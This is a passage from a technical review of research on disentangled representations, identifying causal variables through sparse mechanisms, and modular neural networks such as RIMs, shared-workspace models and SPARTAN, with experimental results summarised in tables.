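This matters more because it is hard to recognise a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried several unsupervised measures, including reconstruction error, and none was reliable. They also chose settings by their score in one case, used them in another, and compared the results with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed, 59.3% when the data set changed, and 54.9% when both the data set and the metric changed.

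Most of the methods also failed to make the final representation independent. The penalties acted on the noisy samples that the decoder receives, but researchers usually take the means as the representation. As the penalty increased, the samples generally became less correlated and the means more correlated. The exception was a method that penalises correlations between the means directly.

### Learning from fewer examples

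Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer labels. But they tested this only by predicting the underlying variables from the representation, and few of their models were well disentangled.

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, chose a harder task, modelled on the Raven's matrices of IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. In every row, one to three properties stay constant, and the solver has to pick the image that completes the last row from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders on single images and then 3,600 reasoning networks on top of them.

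Early in training, up to about 20,000 steps, encoders with higher disentanglement scores tended to give more accurate solvers. By 100,000 steps no strong correlation remained, and reconstruction error predicted accuracy much better. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so even the early period covered about 640,000 puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with encoders trained on pairs of related images and again found a benefit only at low sample sizes.

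So a strong penalty can hurt in the long run if it removes information that the task needs. But the evidence for this harm is limited. Among the better half of the solvers, van Steenkiste and colleagues found little gain from reducing reconstruction error further.

### Unseen combinations

People also hoped that a network with separate variables for shape and position could draw a familiar shape in a new place. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this by withholding images from training in three ways. The easiest test omitted one narrow combination of all the properties, such as small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner. A harder test omitted every square on the right, although the model still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest test omitted every shape on the right.

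All the models passed the mildest test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled they were. When the target was a square on the right, entangled models tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models produced the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true variables. This decoder had a lower error but still couldn't produce the missing combination, so imperfect disentangling was not the only cause of the failure.

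They then tried a task that requires recombination. The model receives two images and an instruction, such as to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. An ordinary VAE penalty, with β = 1, was enough to produce highly disentangled latents here, while models with larger β could not learn the task at all. The results on withheld images had the same pattern as before (the loss is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better):

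| Withheld from training | Disentanglement score | Loss on training images | Loss on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination of all properties | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| All images that pair certain values of some properties | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Part of the range of one property | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

Montero and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by similarity to the training images. They suggest that a network may also need a mechanism for combining variables while keeping them independent.

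More recent work supports this. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a position (x, y). The networks received x and y through separate units. The training set included every value of each coordinate but no positions in the middle of the image. For those positions, the networks drew several spots at once, because they superposed memorised images that shared one coordinate with the target. Measurements at each layer showed that the networks gradually mixed the two coordinates across layers.

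The networks did generalise, and from little data, when Liang and colleagues changed the architecture or selected training images so that the networks represented each coordinate in pixel space. A round spot is the product of a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y, so a network that can draw each stripe only has to learn to multiply them. Generalisation therefore depended on keeping the variables separate during the computation, which a penalty on the latents alone does not ensure.

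Outside such toy tasks, the evidence is more mixed. *FlowComposer* (2026) examines image classifiers that must recognise new pairings of a known attribute with a known object. Removing the part of the network that separates attributes from objects clearly lowered performance on all three data sets. But the separation was far from complete, since the attribute and object branches each still predicted the other's label much better than chance. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes gains in specific settings but no general rule that more disentanglement means better generalisation. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship unclear and focuses on interacting variables, where existing methods struggle.

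*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) addresses the converse question of what must be true of a model that does generalise to new combinations. Its answer, that the model's representations must be linear and orthogonal, is compatible with the earlier failures because a structure can be necessary for generalisation without being enough to produce it.

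### Correlated variables

In most of the popular data sets for testing disentanglement, the underlying variables are independent by design, but in real data they are rarely independent. Träuble and colleagues give the example of height and foot length, which people can imagine varying separately but are correlated in any sample of photographs.

The 45-degree rotation makes no difference to how well a model fits when the variables are independent, but it improves the fit when they are correlated. Suppose height and foot length are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A model with a separate, independent latent for each will generate too many tall people with tiny feet, and its average log-probability per person will be at least 0.51 below the best possible. The sum and difference of the two variables are independent, so a model with one latent for overall size and another for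 how long the feet are relative to height can match the data exactly. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, if the true variables are correlated and the latents have an independent prior, any model that fits the data perfectly must be entangled.

This makes Bengio's objection precise, and their experiments support it. They trained 4,260 models, many on data in which they had made two variables correlated. In one set of images of coloured 3D objects, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. With the strongest correlation, the entanglement score for this pair was 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. The pair's score was 0.13 with a weak correlation and 0.08 with none. When the correlation was strong, the models typically used one latent for the direction in which the two variables rose together and another for deviations from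 it, as in the example of height and feet.

One of these entangled models could still reconstruct large objects at viewing angles that never occurred with that size in training. Together with Montero's result, this suggests that disentangled latents are neither sufficient nor always necessary for handling new combinations. But size and angle are both ordered quantities, so extending a pattern may be easier than combining a new shape with a new position.

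### What can identify the variables instead

The theorem shows that no method can identify the variables from their independence alone. Locatello and colleagues stress that it does not rule out methods that use further assumptions about the data and the model, or some supervision.

A few labels can be enough to reduce entanglement after training. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction to the two entangled latents in trained models, which reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. The correction worked less well for variables without a natural order, such as colour categories.

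They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in only one variable, without telling the model which one. The pairs rule out the 45-degree rotation because a change in size alone would alter both rotated latents. Training on pairs often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even when the variables were strongly correlated. Such pairs might come from neighbouring frames of a video in which a robot arm moves and little else changes. They are harder to get for attributes such as sex or race, which nobody can vary while keeping the person the same.

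In 2025 and 2026, researchers accepted the theorem and looked for better assumptions. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) calls building in suitable biases the field's central challenge, and proposes expressing them as rules that specify which recombinations of latents are valid. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) keeps the unsupervised setting but adds an assumption it calls functional orthogonality.

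Which biases matter most probably depends on the domain. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studied whether models of atoms and molecules store geometry separately from chemical composition. The training task influenced this separation more than symmetries built into the architecture did. This is an easier problem than the one the β-VAE addresses, because the researchers knew both variables in advance.

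*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) replaces the assumption that the variables are statistically independent with the assumption that they act on the data through independent mechanisms. It proves that this can identify groups of variables even when the variables are correlated. Height and foot length could then count as separate because they affect a photograph in different ways, however strongly they are correlated. Related results assume that each mechanism involves only a few variables, which again makes sparsity a condition for finding the variables at all.

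## Recovering variables from sparse causal mechanisms

Rotating size and brightness by 45 degrees produces two mixed variables that are still independent, so a test for independence cannot detect the mixing. But if someone turns down a lamp, brightness falls and size stays the same, whereas both mixed variables change. Favouring explanations that adjust as few variables as possible for each change therefore favours size and brightness over the mixed variables.

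### Changes that alter few mechanisms

A causal mechanism is the rule by which a variable's direct causes determine it. Goyal and Bengio contrast rules that hold in many situations, such as E = mc², with a rule such as "GDP grows by 5% a year", which may fit one country for a while but fails when conditions change. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which Bernhard Schölkopf and others described in 2021, is that only a few mechanisms change at a time.

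Whether this holds depends on how one describes the world. Suppose it rains on half the days in a city, and people carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. In a second city people behave the same way, but it rains on only 10% of days. Someone who stores the chance of rain, and the chance of an umbrella with and without rain, has to change only the first of these three numbers for the second city. Someone who stores the chance of an umbrella, and the chance of rain with and without one, has to change all three. The chance of an umbrella falls from 0.5 to 0.18, the chance of rain given an umbrella from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance of rain given no umbrella from 0.1 to 0.012.

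### Adaptation speed as a test of causal direction

In 2019 Yoshua Bengio and others used this asymmetry to find out which of two variables causes the other. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment and examines when its result holds.

Suppose a cause X and an effect Y each take one of K values. One model stores the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X. The other has the direction backwards and stores the distribution of Y and the distribution of X given Y. Both models can represent the same joint distributions and both start with a perfect fit, so more data from the same distribution would not help to choose between them. An intervention then changes the distribution, and each model takes a gradient step after each new sample. Bengio and his co-authors found that the model with the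 correct direction often adapted faster, and proposed using the speed of adaptation to learn the causal direction.

Their explanation was that the correct model has fewer parameters to update. If the intervention is on the cause and K is 20, the correct model has to update 20 parameters and the backwards model 420. Le Priol and colleagues consider this argument incomplete because the usual bounds on the speed of stochastic gradient descent depend on the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best new ones, not on the number of parameters that have to change. They prove that, when the intervention is on the cause, this squared distance is at least K times as large for the backwards model.

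The factor follows from Bayes' rule. When the log-odds of rain change, the log-odds of rain given an umbrella and of rain given no umbrella both change by the same amount. The backwards model therefore has to make the same correction K times and also correct its distribution for Y. In the umbrella example, K is 2 and the squared distance is about 2.5 times as large.

The advantage can disappear when the intervention is on the effect. Suppose a lottery gives umbrellas to 90% of people whatever the weather. The correct model must change only one of its three numbers, but that number, the chance of an umbrella on a dry day, rises from 10% to 90%. The backwards model must change all three, each by half as much in log-odds, so its squared distance is smaller (14.5 against 19.3). In general, the correct model starts closer only if the new distribution of the effect lies within a certain ball, whose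 centre and radius depend on the original distribution.

Le Priol and colleagues tested this on variables with 20 values, using 100 random joint distributions for each of two sampling methods. They tuned the learning rates for performance after 100 samples.

| How they drew the effect's distribution given the cause | Intervention on the cause | Intervention on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from all distributions | Correct direction clearly faster | Backwards direction faster |
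| With most probabilities close to zero | Correct direction slightly faster | No consistent difference |

Bengio's experiment used uniform sampling. With this method, the model with the correct causal direction still adapts faster on average when interventions are split equally between cause and effect. But uniform sampling also reveals the direction without any intervention, because the effect's overall distribution is an average of many random distributions and so tends to be closer to uniform than the cause's. The second method removes this clue and most of the difference in speed. Fast adaptation is therefore weak evidence of causal direction unless one knows which variable the intervention affected.

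### Two objects and two actions

The adaptation experiment also starts with the right variables, X and Y. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, point out that classical methods for inferring causes also have to be given their variables, whereas scientists often have to discover them from images or other raw measurements. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, proved that sparse dependence is sometimes enough to find the variables.

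A simple example has two objects that slide along a line. One action pushes the first object and another pushes the second. At each step, an object's position z is its previous position plus the push plus Gaussian noise, whose variance is the same for both objects. The learner receives the actions and images of the scene, but not the positions.

We can draw a graph with an edge for every direct influence on a variable's next value. If the variables are the two positions, the graph has four edges, since each position depends on its own past and on one action. Rotating the positions by 45 degrees, as with size and brightness, gives their sum u₁ and their difference u₂, each divided by √2. The noise in u₁ is still independent of the noise in u₂, and neither variable depends on the other's past. But each action now moves both variables, so the graph has six edges.

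No invertible linear mixture of the positions has fewer action edges than the positions themselves. If u = Mz for an invertible matrix M, the pushes a shift u by Ma, so each non-zero entry of M adds an edge from an action to a component of u. An invertible two-by-two matrix has at least two non-zero entries, and if it has exactly two, each component of u is a rescaled copy of a different position. So a learner that fits the data with as few action edges as possible recovers the two positions up to order and scale.

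### The general model and the sparsity penalty

In the general model, the vector zᵗ contains the hidden variables at time t. The learner observes the actions and

xᵗ = f(zᵗ) + noise,

where f is an unknown function, such as the one that turns a scene into an image. Given everything that happened earlier, the hidden variables at time t are independent of one another:

p(zᵗ | past) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢᵗ | parents of zᵢ).

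Each factor is a mechanism. A variable's parents are the earlier variables and actions with an edge to it. Unlike the latents of a β-VAE, the variables can be strongly correlated, because they can influence one another over time. They can also all change at every step, whereas methods that learn from pairs of similar images often assume that some variables stay fixed between the two.

Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of a tree, a robot and a ball. Each object's position depends on its previous position. The tree can stop the robot or deflect the ball, the robot can push the ball, and a remote control steers the robot. The causal graph therefore has seven of twelve possible edges.

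To learn such a model, they train a variational autoencoder with an on-off switch for every possible edge. The network learns the probability that each switch is on, which allows gradient descent to adjust the graph. The training objective rewards a good fit and subtracts a penalty proportional to the number of edges. The penalty must be strong enough to keep the graph from staying too dense, but not so strong that it removes real dependencies.

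A longer paper, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), replaces the penalty with a limit on the expected number of edges. Training starts with every edge allowed and lowers the limit gradually over the first 150,000 of 300,000 steps, which gives the other parameters time to adjust before the graph becomes sparse. Ideally the final limit equals the true number of edges, which a researcher would not normally know.

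### Why sparsity identifies the variables

The main theorem in the longer paper assumes that the learned model fits the distribution of observations perfectly, that the actions influence the variables in sufficiently varied ways, and that the learned graph has no more action edges than the true one. Under these conditions, the learned action edges match the true ones, apart from the order of the variables, and the learned variables can mix the true ones only in ways that these edges permit. A similar theorem covers the edges between variables over time.

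The proof compares the two sets of variables. Let v be the function that turns the learned variables ẑ into the true ones. Because both models describe the same data,

log p̂(ẑ) = log p(v(ẑ)) + log |det Dv(ẑ)|,

where Dv is the matrix of partial derivatives of v, and both probabilities are conditional on the past and the actions. Differentiate both sides with respect to the variables and then with respect to the actions. The last term vanishes because it doesn't involve the actions, which leaves

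Ĥ = Dvᵀ H.

Here H has a row for each true variable and a column for each action, and an entry is zero if the action doesn't affect the variable. Ĥ is the corresponding matrix for the learned variables. In the two-object example, H is the identity matrix divided by the noise variance, so Ĥ has as many non-zero entries as Dv. Ĥ can have only two non-zero entries if each true position depends on just one learned variable. This extends the earlier argument to nonlinear mixtures, where Locatello and colleagues showed that independence alone fails.

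Conditional independence alone doesn't identify the variables, even when the actions are known, because the rotated positions satisfy it as well as the original ones do. An earlier method, iVAE, relies on conditional independence and on variation in the distributions. Its inventors gave Gaussian variables with fixed variance as a counterexample to their guarantee. Lachapelle and colleagues can handle this case because they also use the sparsity of the graph.

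This partly answers when a preference for sparse dependencies will lead an encoder to the right variables, a question that Bengio's consciousness prior left open. Lachapelle and colleagues cite his proposal as an early inspiration and believe they were the first to prove that this preference can be enough. But their graph is more specific than Bengio's factor graph because its edges are directed and run only from earlier to later times.

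### Which variables a graph can separate

A correct graph does not always separate every variable. In the 2021 paper, Lachapelle and colleagues add a graphical criterion that guarantees complete separation. Each variable has a set of parents and a set of variables it influences, and each action has a set of variables it affects. The criterion requires that, for each variable, some of these sets have only that variable in common.

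This can work even when each action affects several variables. Suppose one action moves objects 1 and 2, a second moves 1 and 3, and a third moves 2 and 3. Object 1 is the only one that the first and second actions both move. The first and third share only object 2, and the second and third share only object 3. The graph can therefore separate all three objects, provided the actions' effects are varied enough.

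The criterion also holds without actions if every variable depends on its own past and no two variables influence each other in both directions. The scene with the tree, robot and ball meets this condition.

The longer paper drops the criterion and instead predicts which variables may remain mixed. If the learner uses only the edges from actions, its version of variable i can contain variable j only if every action that affects i also affects j. With only the remote control, this guarantees a learned variable for the robot's position alone, but the others may mix all three positions.

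For edges over time, j can enter the learned version of i only if everything that influences i also influences j, and j also influences everything that i influences. If the robot follows the ball, the two have the same parents and influence the same variables, so they may stay mixed, although the tree remains separate.

This is a serious restriction for physical scenes because objects that touch push on each other. Two such objects can have identical places in the graph, even if the graph is sparse. They would become distinguishable if one action moved only the first object and another moved only the second. So an agent that can act on its surroundings may be able to learn variables that a passive observer cannot.

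### What happens when the assumptions fail

The function f must be invertible, meaning that different hidden states produce different images. If the ball rolls behind the tree, no encoder can recover its position from a single frame. Two identical balls also violate this assumption, since swapping them leaves the image unchanged.

The model also assumes that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next. Lachapelle and colleagues find this reasonable if the steps are short enough, because causal effects cannot travel faster than light. But with a slow camera, the robot may hit the ball between two frames. The new positions of the robot and the ball then depend on each other even given the past, and if this dependence is strong, the model is wrong. Other methods allow variables to influence one another within a time step, but many of them require interventions that each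 target a single variable.

The influences must also vary enough. Suppose an action pushes both objects by the same amount a. The sum of their positions changes but the difference doesn't, so describing the objects by sum and difference takes one edge from the action, while describing them by position takes two. A penalty on edges would then favour the wrong variables. If the action instead moves one object by a and the other by a², no fixed linear combination of the positions cancels its effect, so no linear mixture has fewer edges than the positions.

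Likewise, one intervention on two variables cannot provide enough variation if there is no dependence over time. The variation can come from the system's dynamics or from several interventions that the learner knows share the same targets. Without actions, the general theorem also requires the next state to depend on more than the current one. A stronger assumption about the form of the distributions removes this requirement.

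Finally, the right variables must have a sparse graph. Lachapelle and colleagues describe linear systems in which a rotation makes the graph over time much sparser but adds edges from actions. For example, suppose a spring connects the two objects, so that each object's next position, measured from its resting place, is 0.7 times its own position plus 0.2 times the other's. At each step, the rotated variable u₁ is multiplied by 0.9 and u₂ by 0.5, and neither affects the other.

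| System | Variables | Edges over time | Edges from actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spring, an action for each object | Positions | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Sum and difference | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Spring, an action for each object | Positions | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| | Sum and difference | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Spring, an action for the first object only | Positions | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| | Sum and difference | 2 | 2 | 4 |

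With a spring and two actions, both descriptions have the same total number of edges. With one action, the sum and difference have fewer. They describe the centre of the pair and the stretch of the spring, and a physicist might well choose them, but they are not the positions of the objects. Counting only the edges from actions would favour the positions in all three cases, so the result depends on which edges the researcher penalises.

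The theorem about edges over time doesn't cover the spring because the spring's effects are linear and constant, which Lachapelle and colleagues call "too simple" for disentanglement. They conjecture that realistic dynamics are usually complex enough, but this is an empirical claim that they do not prove.

### Tests on synthetic data

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the 2021 method on data with ten hidden variables and twenty observed ones, using a random neural network as f. In some data sets the hidden variables depended only on their past, and in others only on ten actions. They trained each model with five random seeds.

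Two scores measure how well the learned variables match the true ones. R² measures how well a linear combination of all the learned variables predicts each true variable. The mean correlation coefficient pairs each true variable with a single learned one and averages the strengths of the correlations. A 45-degree rotation of two independent variables with equal variance gets an R² of 1 but a mean correlation of 0.71, so a gap between the scores is a sign that the learned variables mix the true ones.

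Most of the competing methods, which included a variant of the β-VAE and iVAE, had a high R² but a low correlation, so they had captured the information about the variables without separating them. Without its sparsity penalty, the new method performed about as well as these competitors, but with a suitable penalty it performed clearly better. The penalty also made the learned graph more accurate. Only the penalty changed, so the comparison is good evidence that sparsity caused the improvement.

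The researchers chose the penalty strength without using the true variables by adapting a procedure that favours settings under which separate training runs agree. They also excluded any setting that left a graph with fewer than ten edges, which could not separate ten variables. This gave reasonable choices in their tests, but the exclusion rule requires knowing the number of variables, which the theory also assumes is known.

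They then violated the assumptions on purpose. In some data sets the influences did not vary enough, in others the graph failed the criterion, and in others the distributions fell outside the family that the 2021 theorem covers. The penalty still improved the correlation, though by less, in every case except one, in which variables depended on their past in too simple a way. So the theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary. But all these scores measure recovery of the variables and the graph, so they provide little evidence on whether a sparse graph would make a model less capable on a task where the true dependencies are dense.

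### Cells, videos and more natural data

The experiments in the published version of the longer paper (2026) still use synthetic data. The paper cites two applications of representations with sparse mechanisms, one to single cells and one to synthetic video, in which the models adapted faster to unseen interventions. The work on cells fits the theory well because biologists can perturb individual genes and record which ones they perturbed. Neither application involves natural images or language.

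Applying the theorems to natural images or language would be harder. A collection of photographs usually records neither actions nor order in time, so it provides neither kind of edge that the theorems use. Video has a sequence, but objects hide one another and push each other in both directions. Even the form of the model fits language poorly, because it assumes hidden variables that can take any real value, while many of the things that sentences describe, such as who did what to whom, are discrete. Different situations can also produce the same sentence, so the text doesn't determine the hidden state.

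Posner and colleagues nevertheless argue that mechanisms should guide the training of much larger models. They define a mechanism as a set of entities together with the transformation that acts on them, and propose "mechanistic world models" that build predictions from a library of mechanisms. They cite networks that predicted planetary orbits accurately but, as probing showed, had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Similarly, researchers found that attention patterns in models of single cells reflected which genes are active together, not which genes regulate others. Posner and colleagues conclude that training has to encourage mechanisms, because interpreting a model afterwards cannot recover those it never learned.

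## Networks built from modules that exchange little information

One way to encourage separate mechanisms during training is to build a network from modules and limit the information that passes between them. Posner and colleagues trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who observed that complex systems are often nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact much more within subsystems than between them. Two billiard balls, for example, move almost independently until they collide. A network with one module per ball would need to pass information between the modules only around the time of the collision.

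An ordinary recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward, has to learn this separation from data. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, point out that if k independent processes generate the sequence, a fraction (k − 1)/k of the connections (83% for six processes) must become exactly zero to keep the processes apart. Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so their design removes these connections in advance and lets the modules exchange information only through attention.

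### Competing for the input

The design splits the hidden state among several modules, called recurrent independent mechanisms or RIMs. Each is a small recurrent network with its own weights. At every step, each module computes a query from its own state, and attention compares the query with every input element and an extra element of zeros. The modules that put the least attention on this zero element become active. The designer fixes the number of active modules in advance.

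Each active module then updates its state using the parts of the input it attended to. It can then read from the states of all the modules through a second round of attention, which the designer can also restrict to a few modules. Inactive modules keep their states unchanged, so they act as memory. Dividing 600 units into six modules of 100 reduces the number of non-zero weights in each recurrent weight matrix from 360,000 to 60,000, although the attention adds some weights.

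Goyal and colleagues treat each module as a factor in Bengio's sparse factor graph. At each step, attention selects the few variables that the module applies to. Like Bengio, they do not expect those variables to be independent. They see their results as support for the consciousness prior, which Bengio had proposed without an experiment. They tested whether the architecture generalises, but did not test whether people could name what the modules represent.

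### Longer gaps, larger images and more balls

In the copying task, a network reads ten random digits followed by a stretch of blank inputs, and must then reproduce the digits. Goyal and colleagues trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200. In a second task, the network reads an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time and classifies it. For this task, they trained on 14 × 14 pixel images and tested on larger ones.

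| Model | Copying error, 200 blanks | Accuracy, 16 × 16 | Accuracy, 19 × 19 | Accuracy, 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 active | 0.00 | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 3.56 | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Relational memory core, whose memory slots all interact | 0.13 | 89.6% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

All these models copied perfectly with 50 blanks. The transformer was also slightly better than RIMs on the smallest test images, so the advantage of RIMs appeared only as the test data became less like the training data. RIMs still misclassified most of the largest images.

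Further tests show that both sparse activation and communication matter. With 24 modules, the copying error at 200 blanks was zero when between 6 and 20 were active, but rose to 0.42 with 22. When Goyal and colleagues removed communication, the modules generally failed to copy perfectly even with 50 blanks. But the division into modules may explain less of the gain over the LSTM, because a single module with 512 units, which had nothing to compete with but could attend to its own state, had an error of only 0.2. In the image task, accuracy at 19 × 19 was 73.4% with four of six modules active, 43.1% with five and 56.2% with all six. The pattern is erratic, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

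RIMs also predicted the motion of bouncing balls better than an LSTM, whether the models were trained on four balls and tested on six to eight or the reverse. They did better too when a curtain hid part of the scene. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units hardly changed the gap. In a game where an agent has to fetch a particular object, RIMs succeeded every time when the distractors were familiar and did much better than the LSTM when they were new. Replacing the LSTM in an Atari-playing agent with RIMs, without changing any other settings, also greatly improved performance across the suite of games.

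### A shared workspace

The number of possible exchanges in pairwise attention grows with the square of the number of modules. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced these exchanges with a small shared memory, following the global workspace theory that had inspired Bengio. The modules compete to write to a few memory slots, then every module reads from them. With 100 modules and five slots, writing and reading take 500 comparisons each, while pairwise attention takes 10,000. A slot can also combine information from more than two modules before passing it on.

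The bouncing-ball task is the clearest test of whether the workspace should be small. The researchers added the workspace to SCOFF, an earlier modular network with pairwise communication, and varied the number of slots. The separation score measures how well the model keeps different balls in different parts of its representation.

| Workspace slots | Separation score (higher is better) | Prediction error |
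|---|---|---|
| None, pairwise communication | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Limiting communication therefore improved both separation and accuracy here, but the benefit depended on the number of slots. Networks with two slots did worse than networks with no workspace, and networks with ten did only slightly better. Someone building a network for a less familiar problem would have to find the right number by trial.

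The workspace also made it easier to interpret a modular transformer trained to generate images of four digits in a row. Without the workspace, one module was active for every pixel. With it, one module handled the digits near the centre of each quarter, and two others handled the background between the digits and the areas above and below them.

The gain in accuracy was smaller on a harder task, in which a transformer has to track an object in a video while other objects sometimes cover it. Accuracy was 70.83% without the workspace and 71.33% with it, but the reported uncertainties were 0.44 and 0.34 points, so the difference may be chance. The researchers also trained RIMs on one Atari game and then on another. Across 36 pairs of games, the median score with a workspace was 1.13 times the score without it on the first game and 1.11 times on the second.

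### How much ideal specialisation helps

The modules in these experiments might help because each specialises in a part of the problem, or for another reason, such as easier training. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tried to separate these explanations using tasks whose correct division into parts they knew. In the simplest task, a network receives two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label that selects a rule. Each rule is a different weighted sum, such as 2x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − 3x₂. Other tasks used rules suited to attention or to recurrent networks.

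They compared four designs with roughly the same number of parameters. The modular ones had as many modules as there were rules.

| Design | How it chooses modules | What training has to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network, no modules | How to handle all the rules together |
| Modular | From the numbers and the label | That only the label matters, which module takes which rule, and the rules |
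| Modular-op | From the label alone | Which module takes which rule, and the rules |
| GT-Modular | The label assigns each rule its own module | The rules |

With enough capacity, each design can compute everything the designs below it in the table can. So a monolithic network can also represent the ideal solution, and what matters is whether training finds it.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. The ideal design, GT-Modular, performed best most often and learned faster. It had a substantial advantage when there were many rules, both on the training distribution and outside it. With only a few rules, monolithic networks often did about as well, or sometimes better. Modular networks that had to learn their own specialisation usually beat monolithic ones, though often only slightly.

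Training failed to divide the work properly among the modules. Suppose there are four equally common rules, and modules 1 and 2 handle one each, module 4 handles two and module 3 is never active. Mittal and colleagues call this collapse and measure its worst case as 1 − R · min p(m), where R is the number of modules and p(m) is how often module m is active. In this example the score is 1, the highest possible. A score of 0 does not guarantee specialisation, because choosing modules at random would also achieve it. Both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules increased. Making the network choose modules from the label alone helped only a little.

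This suggests that the right modular structure improves performance, but that training a modular architecture doesn't reliably produce it. The result may not apply fully to RIMs, because the modular networks in this study mixed the outputs of all their modules instead of activating only a few. The researchers also didn't tune the settings. They drew new data at every training step, so they didn't test training on scarce data, where a good prior helps most. Their tests outside the training distribution used more widely spread numbers or different sequence lengths, but not new combinations of rules.

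### Learning which objects interact at each moment

RIMs activate the same number of modules at every step, although a scene may contain many interactions at one moment and none at the next. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) lets the number vary. It is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, and is built as a transformer in which each token describes one object.

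Ordinary attention gives every pair of objects a positive weight, so irrelevant objects can still affect the prediction, and the largest weight may not indicate a true cause. SPARTAN adds an on-off switch for each pair. The switch that lets object j influence object i is on with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where qᵢ and kⱼ are the usual attention query and key and σ maps their dot product to a number between 0 and 1. These vectors depend on the current state, so the model can connect two balls when they are about to collide and disconnect them when they are far apart.

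Information can also travel indirectly. If one layer passes information from a ball to a paddle and the next passes it from the paddle to a second ball, the first ball affects the second although no single layer connects them. SPARTAN therefore penalises the number of paths through all L layers, given by the entries of

Ā = (A^L + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I),

where A^l contains the switches in layer l and the identity matrix I represents each object's connection to itself.

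The training procedure first measures the prediction error of a fully connected model and uses it as a target. It removes connections only when SPARTAN's error is below this target. The aim is to find the sparsest graph that predicts as accurately as the fully connected model.

Lei and colleagues compared SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer and a model that learns one fixed graph. They tested the models on a version of the game Pong, a physics simulator called CREATE with balls, ladders and cannons, and recordings of real traffic. Graph error is the average number of edges by which the learned graph differs from the reference graph.

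| Measure (lower is better) | SPARTAN | Transformer | Fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, prediction error | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| Pong, graph error | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE, prediction error | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| CREATE, graph error | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Traffic, prediction error | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |
| Traffic, graph error | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |

SPARTAN's graphs were much more accurate than the transformer's, and its predictions were about as good or better. In Pong, for example, the transformer's graph wrongly showed the score influencing the ball. The transformer had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers used the true graph to choose the best cut-off for its attention weights. The traffic result is weaker evidence, because its reference graphs are human judgements that Lei and colleagues call subjective.

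SPARTAN also adapted better than the transformer after five examples from an environment with changed dynamics. The method of adaptation may explain part of the difference, because SPARTAN adjusted only a single vector representing the change, while the transformer needed fine-tuning. But the fixed-graph model used a similar vector and did worse than SPARTAN.

SPARTAN's main limitation is that it doesn't find the objects itself. In both simulations, the researchers gave it masks that showed which pixels belonged to which object. Its task is therefore easier than the one Lachapelle and colleagues took on, which was to recover the variables as well as the graph. Lei and colleagues also don't prove a theorem about when the learned graph is correct.

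Later work has used the same approach with mixed success. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) adapts SPARTAN to learn which parts of a system each physical parameter affects. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) tests the sparsity penalty on two architectures. In a state space model, a type of recurrent network, removing the penalty raised the prediction error only from 0.00029 to 0.00035. The graph error rose from 1.41 to 16.40 because the model connected every pair of objects, so a model can predict well with a meaningless graph. Penalising connections does not guarantee a good graph either, since the other architecture had a graph error of 11.15 even with the penalty.

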